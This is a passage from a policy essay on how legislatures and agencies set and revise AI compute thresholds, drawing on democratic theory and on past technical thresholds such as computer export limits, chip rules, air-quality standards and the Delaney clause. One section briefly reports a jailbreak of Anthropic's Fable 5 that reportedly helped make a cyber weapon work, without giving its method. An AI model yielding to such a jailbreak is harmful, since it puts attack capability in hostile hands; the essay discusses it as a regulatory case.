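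Kumar and Manning's median forecasts for the end of 2028 put 84 models between these two thresholds. If the models' compute is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, their average probability of being dangerous is about 3.7%, so about 3 are dangerous and 81 are harmless. Kim considers missing those three as bad as needlessly burdening about 31 models, so for Kim the lower threshold isn't worth burdening 81. Lopez considers it as bad as needlessly burdening about 310, which clearly justifies the lower threshold.

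| Weight on a missed model (M / B) | Compute at which the odds of danger are even | Resulting threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Kim) | 10^27 | 10^26 |
| 100 (Lopez) | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| 10 (Kim, after new evidence) | 10^26 | 10^25 |

In the last row, Kim has learned that models become dangerous with a tenth of the compute and arrives at the same number as Lopez. If the agency publishes only 10^25, outsiders can't tell whether it has learned something about AI or become more cautious.

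Agencies have reasons to leave that unclear. Wendy Wagner found in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation* (1995) that agencies exaggerated the role of science in decisions that also rested on policy. Judges tend to defer to an agency's technical findings, and a decision that looks scientific attracts less political criticism. An official in Lopez's position could therefore present a view about acceptable risk as a finding about training compute.

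The philosopher Richard Jeffrey suggested in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others. For a compute threshold, the agency's scientists would publish their odds, and the legislature or a politically accountable official would set M / B. The separation can't be complete, because judgements about error also go into the odds, as Douglas's borderline slides show. But it would make the largest value judgement public. An agency could also publish the thresholds that follow from several different weights, so that readers could see how much the threshold depends on them.

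### Secret cut scores

Under Executive Order 14409, the cyber test and its threshold are secret, but companies can decline to take part. Suppose Congress made the same threshold compulsory.

Keeping the threshold secret would weaken most of these justifications. Christiano says that citizens need reasonable confidence that the government is pursuing the aims they chose, and a secret threshold gives them very little basis for it. Pettit's developer can't contest a score without knowing what it measures. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *What Deliberative Democracy Means* that people owe each other reasons for the rules they impose, and that those reasons must be public and comprehensible to the people bound by them. Mashaw's argument is also affected, because voters can't hold a President responsible for a threshold they know nothing about.

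The government has good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, but it can still publish the score at which a model is covered. Announcing that a model is covered if it completes 60% of a set of network attacks, and explaining why 60% is the right level, would tell an attacker little. The government would need a separate reason to hide that figure, for example that it reveals how well American systems can withstand an attack.

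Thompson argues in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens should be able to debate in public whether to keep something secret, even if they can't know the secret. Congress could hold that debate before passing the law. It could also let the developer's lawyers, with security clearance, examine the tasks and challenge the score. Their access would help the developer more than the public, who would still have to take someone else's word that the threshold was sensible.

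### The June 2026 directive

The US government has already restricted AI models without using a threshold of any kind. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The company now needed an export licence to give access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

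Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, which the company understood to be about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the two sides' disagreement about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

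A compute threshold would not have helped with the Fable 5 jailbreak. The jailbreak became known after the model's release and concerned its safeguards, which do not depend on the number of operations used in training. This is a good argument for giving officials some discretion to act on unforeseen dangers that no metric covers.

Rozenshtein calls the directive a "standardless export letter". The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber skills. Outsiders could only choose between Sacks's account and Anthropic's, because there was no published measure of how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Such a measure would have let them check whether Anthropic was being treated differently from its competitors.

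Mashaw's theory offers the best defence of the directive. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who serves an elected President, signed the letter, so anyone who objected knew whom to blame. But the government had not published its reasons, so voters had little to judge him by.

Its legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users from certain countries, while the order applied to foreign nationals from any country. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department still lacked this power.

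An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. By then most users had been without the models for over two weeks, so a right to sue did little to help anyone who needed the models in June.

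The withdrawal had no published standard either. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as relying on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. According to DW, he said Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Another developer could not learn from these statements how secure a model has to be. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could identify the technical parameters that worry it and publish a control based on them.

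Suspension also needs stronger evidence than reporting. Lopez used a weight of 100 in the formula for a reporting duty. Suppose that a mistaken suspension does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless report, and that a correct one prevents 10 times as much harm as a report would. The weight then falls from 100 to 1, and Lopez would suspend a model only if it had at least a 50% chance of being dangerous, whereas a 1% chance was enough to require a report. Someone can therefore consistently accept an agency's power to move a reporting threshold but reject its power to move a suspension threshold on the same evidence. A mistaken suspension does less harm if it is short, so a short suspension can rest on weaker evidence than a long one.

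### A threshold written by the company it binds

After the dispute, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on the missing standard, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, according to Quartz (2026). The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broad the gain is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon and how easy it is to discover. If an agency adopted the scale with a cut score, the companies that wrote it would have helped decide when the government could restrict their own products.

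Anthropic's draft federal bill raises the same problem more directly. Its compute threshold of 10^25 is not obviously self-serving, because it covers at least as many of the company's own models as the 10^26 threshold in the state laws. A financial condition like the one in its policy framework would also protect small competitors.

The suspension clause, which leaves the decision to a federal judge, favours the company more clearly. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, the government could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The company had good reason to propose such a clause, having lost two products because of a letter. The clause may also be good policy, given how the June directive worked, but the company's interest in it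 is a reason to seek evidence from someone else.

Christiano would let companies supply expertise as long as citizens choose the trade-offs. The $1 billion figure is a trade-off, so he would want elected representatives to debate it. He also wants the expert community to be diverse enough that no single group dominates it. In the opening chapter of the book that contains his essay, Jane Mansbridge and colleagues describe what happens when institutions become too tightly linked to correct each other's mistakes. This could happen in AI policy if the same few organisations build the models, design the tests and advise the agencies.

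Regulatory capture is probably a greater danger when an agency revises a threshold than when a legislature first sets it. Journalists and campaigners follow a major bill, but few will read a notice revising a compute threshold, while affected companies will send lawyers. Havasy (2023) thinks that agencies have to earn legitimacy through their own relationship with citizens, and would bring back limits on private contacts between officials and interested parties. A public record of who proposed each number would also help. If the agency adopted a company's figure, it would have to show that it had reached the same figure with evidence the company did not provide.

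### Adding duties and removing them

The FRONTIER Act allows only increases in the threshold. An increase releases companies from duties and binds nobody new, which makes the delegation easier to defend in court but no easier to justify democratically. An official who raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27 cancels duties that the legislature imposed on every developer between those levels. The English Bill of Rights of 1689 condemned the Crown's practice of suspending laws without Parliament's consent, and the King's relieving people of a burden was not accepted as a defence.

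Lowering the threshold also meets more resistance than raising it. The companies newly covered by a lower threshold know who they are, have money at stake and can go to court. A higher threshold slightly increases the risk to millions of people, but none of them can point to a particular injury, and American and EU courts may refuse to hear them for that reason. If decisions are legitimate because they can be contested, as Pettit believes, a decision that only companies can contest is legitimate only towards companies. A statute could correct this by letting a public advocate or a state attorney general challenge an increase in the threshold.

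An agency should also have to give equally good reasons whether it extends the rules to more developers or exempts some. Evidence that models trained with between 10^26 and 10^27 operations are safe would justify exempting their developers, and so would a finding that the reports had cost a lot and revealed nothing. An industry complaint that the threshold is old would not be enough.

### Common ground and remaining disputes

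Christiano, Richardson, Pettit and Mashaw start from different ideas of democracy, but their arguments support many of the same conditions. The statute should name the harm it is meant to prevent and state whether the threshold tracks a fixed level of danger or the leading models. The agency should publish its evidence and, separately, the weight it gave to each kind of error. People on both sides of the threshold should be able to challenge the result before someone outside the agency, and elected politicians should be able to overrule it. These conditions matter more if the agency can stop a model than if it can only ask for a report. Schoenbrod would still object unless the legislature voted on the new threshold.

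The EU's power to amend Article 51 meets several of these conditions. Parliament and the Council can block a new threshold, and the Commission normally consults the public on a draft. The main gaps are that the threshold's purpose is unclear and that ordinary citizens have difficulty getting to court. The June directive met almost none of these conditions.

The theories disagree about who may decide how much weight to give missed models. Suppose a new President takes office and his agency raises the threshold from 10^26 to 10^27. It has no new evidence about AI and openly says that it cares less about missed models than the previous administration did. Mashaw would say this is how elections are supposed to work. Richardson would accept the change only if the agency had reasoned it through in public, with people who might be harmed as well as developers. Pettit would ask whether those people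 could get an impartial hearing, and might prefer to give the decision to a body that the President can't dismiss. Mashaw would object that this cuts the link to the voters. Christiano would say that citizens should set the weight through the legislature, so the President should have asked Congress to change it.

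## How technical thresholds in other laws have aged

Legislatures were writing technical thresholds into law long before anyone proposed one for AI, so there is a record of what officials did with the power to revise them. The cases here concern computers, chips, air pollution, food additives and sums of money. They are well documented because auditors, judges or lobbyists took an interest, which tends to happen when a threshold causes trouble. They can therefore show how revision goes wrong, but they are not a random sample and can't be used to estimate how often it does.

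### American computer exports

In the 1990s an American company needed a licence to sell a fast computer to certain countries, because governments can use such machines to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Officials measured a computer's speed by its composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold rose from 195 MTOPS in 1992 to 1,500 in 1994 (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*).

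In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Tier 3 included China, Russia, India and Pakistan. Without a licence, exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in these countries and up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers. The President could change these levels without new legislation. Under this system, Russia reportedly evaded the licence rules to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

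Congress added a check in the National Defense Authorization Act for 1998, passed in November 1997. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of four departments objected within ten days, the sale needed a licence. The President could raise the notification level only after sending Congress a report and waiting 180 days. The report had to cover the foreign availability of computers between the old and new levels, their military uses, and the effect of those uses on national security. *HR 3680*, a House bill, would have cut the wait to 30 days, but in October 2000 Congress set it at 60 days.

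The table gives the levels for tier 3, using the civilian licence level where there were two. The first two rows predate the tiers. Several of the exact dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of Feburary 3, 2006* (2006).

| Announced | Licence needed above | Notification needed above |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | No such duty |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | No such duty |
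| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000, under the 1998 act |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from early 2000 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from 14 August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from 26 February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from 20 March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops, from April 2006 |

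After three and a half years without a change, the licence threshold rose five times in thirty months. Without an increase, the 1996 threshold would have covered many office machines by 2004, when an ordinary new desktop ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Because of the compulsory wait, the 28,000 notification level took effect after President Clinton had already announced 85,000, and it lasted 22 days. *High Performance Computers* (2001), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, promised a review every six months, so with a 180-day wait each new level would have taken effect just as officials were reviewing it again.

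### The case for 190,000 MTOPS

Congress required its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to check the President's reasons for each change. GAO could not assess the July 1999 levels because officials had justified them with the terms "widely available" and "uncontrollable", which no law or regulation defined. It also found the January 2001 increase inadequately justified.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examines the next increase, to 190,000 MTOPS. An industry coalition had asked the Commerce Department for a higher threshold in August 2001. Companies told officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which ran at about 190,000 MTOPS, would flood the market in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report to Congress and found that by May 2002 only one, Unisys, was making such a server. A Unisys executive was co-chairman of the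 industry coalition. Commerce had done no formal study of foreign availability, and senior officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for one.

The State Department conceded that the analysis had gaps but argued that control was hopeless anyway, because anyone could link many small computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) had itself found that clusters could reach about 70,000 MTOPS when the licence threshold was 28,000. The Defense Department replied in an October 2001 analysis that clusters did not match single large machines. State was probably right about the trend, since Chinese clusters were on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers by 2006.

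These arguments concerned what the government could control, but the 1998 act also required it to consider danger. A 2001 Energy Department study concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's weapon designers. The licence threshold was already far above that. Defense officials told GAO that the 190,000 MTOPS figure was based on the market and the limits of control, not on military uses.

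This made some sense, since an export control achieves little once the buyer can get an equivalent machine elsewhere. A reporting duty on AI developers is different because a California laboratory's report on a dangerous model is useful to the state whether or not a Chinese laboratory has trained one too. The availability argument of 2002 therefore doesn't apply, and someone who wants to raise an AI reporting threshold because of foreign competition has to argue from cost.

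The notification duty looks like a better model for AI. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* counted 4,092 computers that the government approved for sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999. Only 141, or 3.4%, required a licence. Officials could therefore set a fairly low threshold, review many sales briefly and reserve the full procedure for a few, much as Heim and Koessler propose for compute.

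### Replacing the metric

Officials raised the threshold seven times in about eight years, but they took more than a decade to replace the metric. In 1995 a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments called MTOPS a poor benchmark. By 2000 government experts and industry representatives were telling GAO that it was outdated and invalid. When GAO repeated the criticism in 2002, Commerce replied that the 1998 act required it to use MTOPS. The State Department added that agencies had been studying alternatives for over 15 years, and that one alternative, adjusted gigaflops, would be unacceptable to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions on computers.

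In December 2005 the Wassenaar countries agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance in weighted teraflops, which seems closely related to the one the State Department had ruled out. The United States adopted it in April 2006.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old formula had come to overstate the scientific power of cheap chips by as much as a factor of two. It counted operations on short numbers, which these chips could now do quickly to process sound and video. The new formula counts only floating-point operations on long numbers. It multiplies the peak rate by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. If two machines both peak at one trillion operations a second, the vector machine scores 0.9 and the other 0.3.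 The threshold was 0.75, so only the vector machine needed a licence.

The statute was less of an obstacle than Commerce had claimed. Although it refers to adjusting the "composite theoretical performance level", President Bush reported the new level to Congress in the new unit. Later administrations did the same for further increases. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* mentions a report from February 2011, and the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions another from June 2016.

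While rewriting its rules in 2006, the bureau also found an old figure of 500 MTOPS in a provision on processing licence applications. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it while raising the main threshold. AI laws could have the same problem if drafters copy 10^26 into several provisions and give an agency power to change it in only one of them.

Of the metrics in this section, MTOPS is the most similar to training compute. Both measure computation, and both lose their meaning as designs change. MTOPS had an official formula, whereas *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. The MTOPS formula made calculations consistent, but it did not keep the metric useful.

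### Chips designed to fit under a limit

The United States has increasingly restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence for an AI chip only if it reached two limits. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handled. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips.

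Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second and needed a licence. On 7 November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia confirmed that it was selling the A800 in China. This chip had the same score but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, so it did not need a licence. The government had written to Nvidia about the A100 in August, which gave the company a head start. In March 2023 Nvidia followed with the H800, a version of its newer and much faster H100.

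The Commerce Department announced a new rule on 17 October 2023 that took effect a month later. The rule dropped the data-exchange limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added a measure called performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, to stop buyers from getting the same power from several smaller chips. Denser chips needed a licence at lower scores.

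Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a score of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. Its density is about 2.9, and at 3.2 the limit would have dropped to 1,600. The H20 also reads its memory faster than the original H100, which helps a model answer users quickly, but the rule did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, but by July it had promised to grant the licences.

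| Chip | Processing score | Data exchange, gigabytes a second | Licence under the 2022 rule | Licence under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No, until the April 2025 decision |

Nvidia responded publicly in one month. The government took just over twelve, which is quick for a regulator and far quicker than the replacement of MTOPS, but the year of legal sales mattered. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to stay outside the 2022 rule, and those chips supplied the 2.8 million chip-hours behind the model's compute count.

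An AI developer can adjust a training run at least as easily as Nvidia can adjust a chip, but it usually has less reason to. A chip above the limit lost most of the Chinese market, while a developer whose model exceeds 10^26 operations mainly has to write reports and a safety framework. So far there is little evidence that developers size their runs to avoid a legal threshold. Sam McCandlish has said that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10^26 operations, but the company may have had purely technical reasons for that. If a law banned training above a threshold, developers' incentive would be much closer to Nvidia's, and legislators should expect many models just below the threshold.

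### Air-quality standards

The EPA's health standards under the Clean Air Act limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress ordered the agency to review every standard by the end of 1980 and at least every five years after that, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency must end each review with a decision, which can be to keep the old number.

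| Pollutant | Final decisions on the health standard, to 2024 | Longest gap between them |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Particles | 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 10 years |
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 1985, 1994, 2011 | 17 years |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 14 years |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1996, 2010, 2019 | 14 years |

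Only two of these 19 gaps are shorter than five years, and in one more case the agency missed the deadline by less than three months. Even the 2024 decision on particles came about because a new administration reopened its predecessor's decision, not through an ordinary review. The new administration lowered the main limit from 12 micrograms per cubic metre to 9, largely on the same evidence. Like Kim and Lopez, the two administrations seem to have differed mostly in how they weighed the risks.

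Lawsuits forced many of the reviews. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue the EPA for failing to perform a mandatory duty, such as meeting a review deadline. In 1994 a federal judge in Arizona ordered the EPA to finish its overdue review of the particle limits, which led to the 1997 limits that industry challenged in Whitman v. American Trucking. Judges in these suits can order the EPA to make a decision, but they can't tell it what limit to set.

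The EPA designed its 1978 air standard for lead to keep nearly all children below 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. The Centers for Disease Control lowered its level of concern to 10 in 1991, but the EPA did not change the air standard until 2008, when it cut the limit from 1.5 micrograms per cubic metre to 0.15. It did so under a court-ordered deadline, after an environmental group and a couple who lived near a lead smelter in Herculaneum, Missouri, sued in 2004.

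A pollutant's concentration is a much better indicator of harm than training compute, because the pollutant itself, such as lead, harms people. The air standards still fell badly behind, since the agency had other work and any new number was likely to be disputed. Whatever review interval a legislature sets for an AI threshold, officials will probably miss it unless someone can take them to court. The Commission's duty to amend the EU threshold has no deadline.

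### The Delaney clause

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The provision, named after Congressman James Delaney, sets no minimum amount, so the legal threshold is zero, and only Congress can change it.

In practice, the zero limit was the smallest amount a laboratory could detect. In the 1950s chemists generally measured residues in parts per million. By the 1980s they could often measure parts per billion, so they could detect violations about a thousand times smaller. Scientists were also testing more chemicals on animals and finding more that caused tumours. The clause therefore covered more and more products, although its text stayed the same.

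A similar clause covered dyes. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved two dyes for cosmetics after estimating that one carried a lifetime cancer risk of at most one in 9 million and the other at most one in 19 billion. In 1987 a court held that the clause allowed no exception for trivial risks.

The law let the EPA weigh benefits against risks when it set limits for pesticide residues on raw crops. But if processing concentrated a residue above the raw limit, as can happen when tomatoes become paste, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney clause applied. In 1988 the EPA announced that it would tolerate negligible risks, roughly one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. Kathleen Les and others challenged its decision to allow four pesticides on that basis. In Les v. Reilly (1992), a federal appeals court ruled against the agency, because the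 text was clear and any change was up to Congress.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the Delaney Clause, which was then 38 years old. The Food Quality Protection Act instead required "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from residues in both raw and processed food, and gave the EPA ten years to reassess existing limits. The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3 because the dye had caused cancer in rats, although the agency said the mechanism does not occur in humans.

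No AI law has a threshold of zero, but a capability standard could expand in the same way. Suppose a statute covered any model that an evaluation finds able to help someone make a biological weapon. Because evaluators keep getting better at drawing out what a model can do, a model that passed in 2027 might fail in 2029 even if neither the model nor the statute had changed, and the extra help revealed might be tiny. Writing a minimum amount of help into the statute would prevent this. The Delaney clause is a weaker guide to compute thresholds, because better measurement makes them more accurate but not stricter.

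### Ten thousand dollars in cash

American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. The Treasury set that figure by regulation in 1972 and left it unchanged for more than half a century, although it had the power to change it. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would be over $70,000 today. Banks now file roughly 20 million of these reports a year, many for sums that would have been worth far less than $10,000 in 1972. Customers also split their deposits to stay under the threshold, which Congress made a crime in 1986.

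The threshold for reporting mergers to the antitrust authorities began the same way. Congress set it at $15 million in 1976 and left it there for over twenty years. In 2000 Congress raised it to $50 million and tied later changes to the size of the economy. The Federal Trade Commission has adjusted it by formula every year since 2005, and it reached $133.9 million in 2026. The formula can also lower the threshold, which fell from $94 million to $92 million in 2021 after the economy shrank. Nobody has to lobby for these changes, and companies can predict them fairly well.

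Legislators could easily index the monetary thresholds in AI laws the same way, including California's fixed $500 million revenue condition. Compute thresholds are harder to index because there are official statistics on the size of the economy but none on the largest training run or the rate of algorithmic progress. A formula also corrects for only one known cause of drift, and it doesn't show whether the merger threshold or a compute threshold still serves its purpose.

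### Patterns across the cases

The power to revise a threshold was not enough to get it revised in any of these cases. The Treasury had that power but did not change the cash threshold, and the EPA had both the power and a deadline but still needed pressure from the courts. Revisions mostly came when someone outside the agency had a reason to demand them and a way to do so. Computer makers wanted higher export thresholds and had easy access to the Commerce Department, so those thresholds rose. People living with polluted air could go to court, and the lead standard fell. For AI, most of the organised pressure would probably come from developers.

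Changing an indicator was usually harder than changing a number, but the two export cases suggest that the difficulty depends as much on procedure as on science. The chip rule had no equivalent of the 1998 act, and the Commerce Department could rewrite the rule's formula in a year without waiting for Congress or the Wassenaar countries. The EU's Article 51 is closer to the older computer controls, since the Commission can change the number but probably not the indicator. If the computer case is a guide, the EU could keep adjusting its compute threshold for years after most experts have stopped considering compute a good indicator.

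The export officials had to report on availability, military uses and national security, but they wrote mainly about availability because they could get that information from manufacturers. An agency revising an AI threshold would face a similar temptation. It could look up the size of the largest training runs in an afternoon, while working out how much compute now produces a dangerous capability could take months of testing. Unless the statute requires the agency to publish that capability finding before changing the threshold, the threshold will probably track the size of the largest training runs, whatever the legislature intended.

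## How long a trigger should bind

A legislature that writes a threshold of 10^26 operations into a statute also decides how long that number will last, even if the statute contains no dates. Four periods are easy to confuse. The life of the duty is how long developers must file reports or manage risks. The life of the threshold is how long one number determines who owes that duty. The life of the power to revise is how long another body may change the number. The review interval is the longest time that may pass before someone must re-examine the number.

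One of these periods can end while the others continue. For example, if Parliament or the Council opposed renewing the Commission's power in 2029, the 10^25 threshold would stay in force, but only a new EU law could change it.

| | EU AI Act, Article 51 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Life of the duty | No end date | No end date |
| Life of the threshold | Until the Commission or the legislature changes it | Until the legislature changes it |
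| Life of the power to revise | Five-year terms that renew automatically | No agency has the power |
| Review interval | None for the threshold; the Commission must evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that | One year, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

### What happens if nobody acts

Legislatures can control these periods in several ways. A sunset clause ends a rule or a power on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires someone to examine the rule by a set date. Indexing changes the number by a formula. The law also needs a default for what happens if nobody acts.

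Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in that it expires unless the legislature renews it. The difference is large in practice because passing a statute takes so much effort.

Suppose a statute sets a threshold of 10^26 operations and requires the legislature to reconsider it by 1 January 2029. The two chambers can't agree, and the date passes. The table shows how three possible defaults would affect a company whose largest model used 3 × 10^25 operations and another whose largest model used 3 × 10^26.

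| Default | Company at 3 × 10^25 | Company at 3 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| The old number stays | Still exempt | Still covered |
| The duty ends | Still exempt | Released |
| The threshold falls to 10^25 | Newly covered | Still covered |

The default also determines who has to win a vote. If the old number stays, anyone who thinks it is wrong has to win one to change it. If the duty ends, its supporters need a majority to keep it, and its opponents only have to delay the vote. If the threshold falls, companies whose models are between the old and new numbers have a reason to present evidence that those models are safe.

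*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* quotes a clause from the last version of California's SB 1047 that would have kept the original thresholds in place after 1 January 2027 until the Government Operations Agency adopted new ones. The agency would have had a target date for doing so but faced no consequence for missing it.

Congress chose a tightening default for hazardous waste in 1984. It banned land disposal of untreated waste in stages, with each ban taking effect on a set date unless the EPA had issued treatment standards for that group of wastes. The EPA has missed most of its deadlines for reviewing air standards, but it finished the last group of waste standards in May 1990, the month of the final deadline, 8 May.

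A tightening default could work for AI too. The legislature would choose both numbers, so it would delegate very little. But an agency might miss the date only because it was short of staff, and developers of harmless models would then bear the burden. This default therefore suits reporting duties better than suspensions.

### How often to revise the number

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how soon a threshold needs replacing. Suppose its meaning changes by a factor d each year, and the law can tolerate a number that is wrong by a factor of k. After t years the error is d^t, which reaches k when

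t = ln k / ln d

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Yearly change (d) | Time until the threshold is wrong by a factor of 3 | Time until it is wrong by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 22 months | 47 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 25 months |
| 4 | 10 months | 20 months |
| 6 | 7 months | 15 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that the threshold was right when it was set, that change is steady and in one direction, and that the legislature has decided whether it should follow a fixed capability or the leading models. The value of d is uncertain, and k should be larger for a reporting duty than for a power to suspend models.

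The formula gives the time between one number taking effect and the next, so work on the next number has to begin before that time is up. An EU revision would take an estimated 10 months with the quick procedure and 18 with the slow one. If d and k are both 3, the Commission would have to start the next revision within two months of the last one taking effect, even with the quick procedure. With the slow procedure, a number based on evidence from the start of the process would already be wrong by a factor of 5 when it took effect.

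California's timetable is no better. If the legislature acts on the department's first recommendations in 2027, the new law would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. At d = 3, a threshold that was right when SB 53 took effect would be off by a factor of nine by then.

Officials could double the interval by setting the threshold for a later date. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, they could choose the threshold that will be correct in a year. It would be three times too low at first, correct after one year and three times too high after two.

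A legislature could also write a schedule into the statute that divides the threshold by three each year. This requires only a rough forecast, not official statistics. If the true rate were 6, the error would double each year and take 19 months to reach a factor of 3, compared with 7 months for a fixed threshold. If the true rate were 1.8, the schedule would lower the threshold too fast, but it would still take 26 months to be off by a factor of 3, slightly longer than a fixed threshold. If compute stopped falling, the schedule would do harm until someone halted it.

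### Binding later legislatures

A legislature normally can't make its choice of threshold permanent. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) discusses the American rule that one legislature may not bind its successors. In Newton v. Commissioners (1879), the Supreme Court held that Ohio's legislature could move the seat of Mahoning County from the town of Canfield, even though an earlier legislature had "permanently established" it there. Under this rule, if Congress required a two-thirds majority to change a 10^26 threshold, a later Congress could still change the threshold by an ordinary majority.

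Posner and Vermeule want to abandon the rule. Ordinary statutes last until someone repeals them, which they see as one compromise between stability and flexibility. Congress can already choose more flexibility by adding a sunset clause, so they think it should also be able to choose more stability. Most scholars disagree. But as Posner and Vermeule point out, early legislatures have more practical power than later ones with or without the rule, because their choices persist through inertia.

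The founders of the United States argued about how long a law should bind. Thomas Jefferson thought that every law should expire after 19 years, because no generation had the right to bind the next. James Madison replied that nobody could say when one generation ended, and that people with something at stake would fight as each expiry date approached. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry warned that if a revenue law had no end date, the President or a single chamber could block its repeal. They could block the repeal of a compute threshold fixed by statute in the same way.

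The Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued that this would improve debate by forcing Congress to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in public. Gersen is less sure that expiry dates have this effect, because a temporary law may be easier to pass and its renewal may get less scrutiny. He still recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks, since they give legislators a set occasion to use what they have learned.

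### Whether deadlines produce real reviews

Many promised reviews seem never to have happened. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for American programmes that update old rules as knowledge improves. They examined 32 initiatives, mostly on health, safety and the environment. Six were promises to review existing rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place.

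Some other agencies changed rules without gathering new evidence. The highway safety agency studied how well its past rules had worked, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used the studies to adjust them. Only five programmes both committed to re-examining a policy and systematically collected evidence for doing so, a combination McCray and colleagues call planned adaptation. The five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, and nutrition standards for people and for animals.

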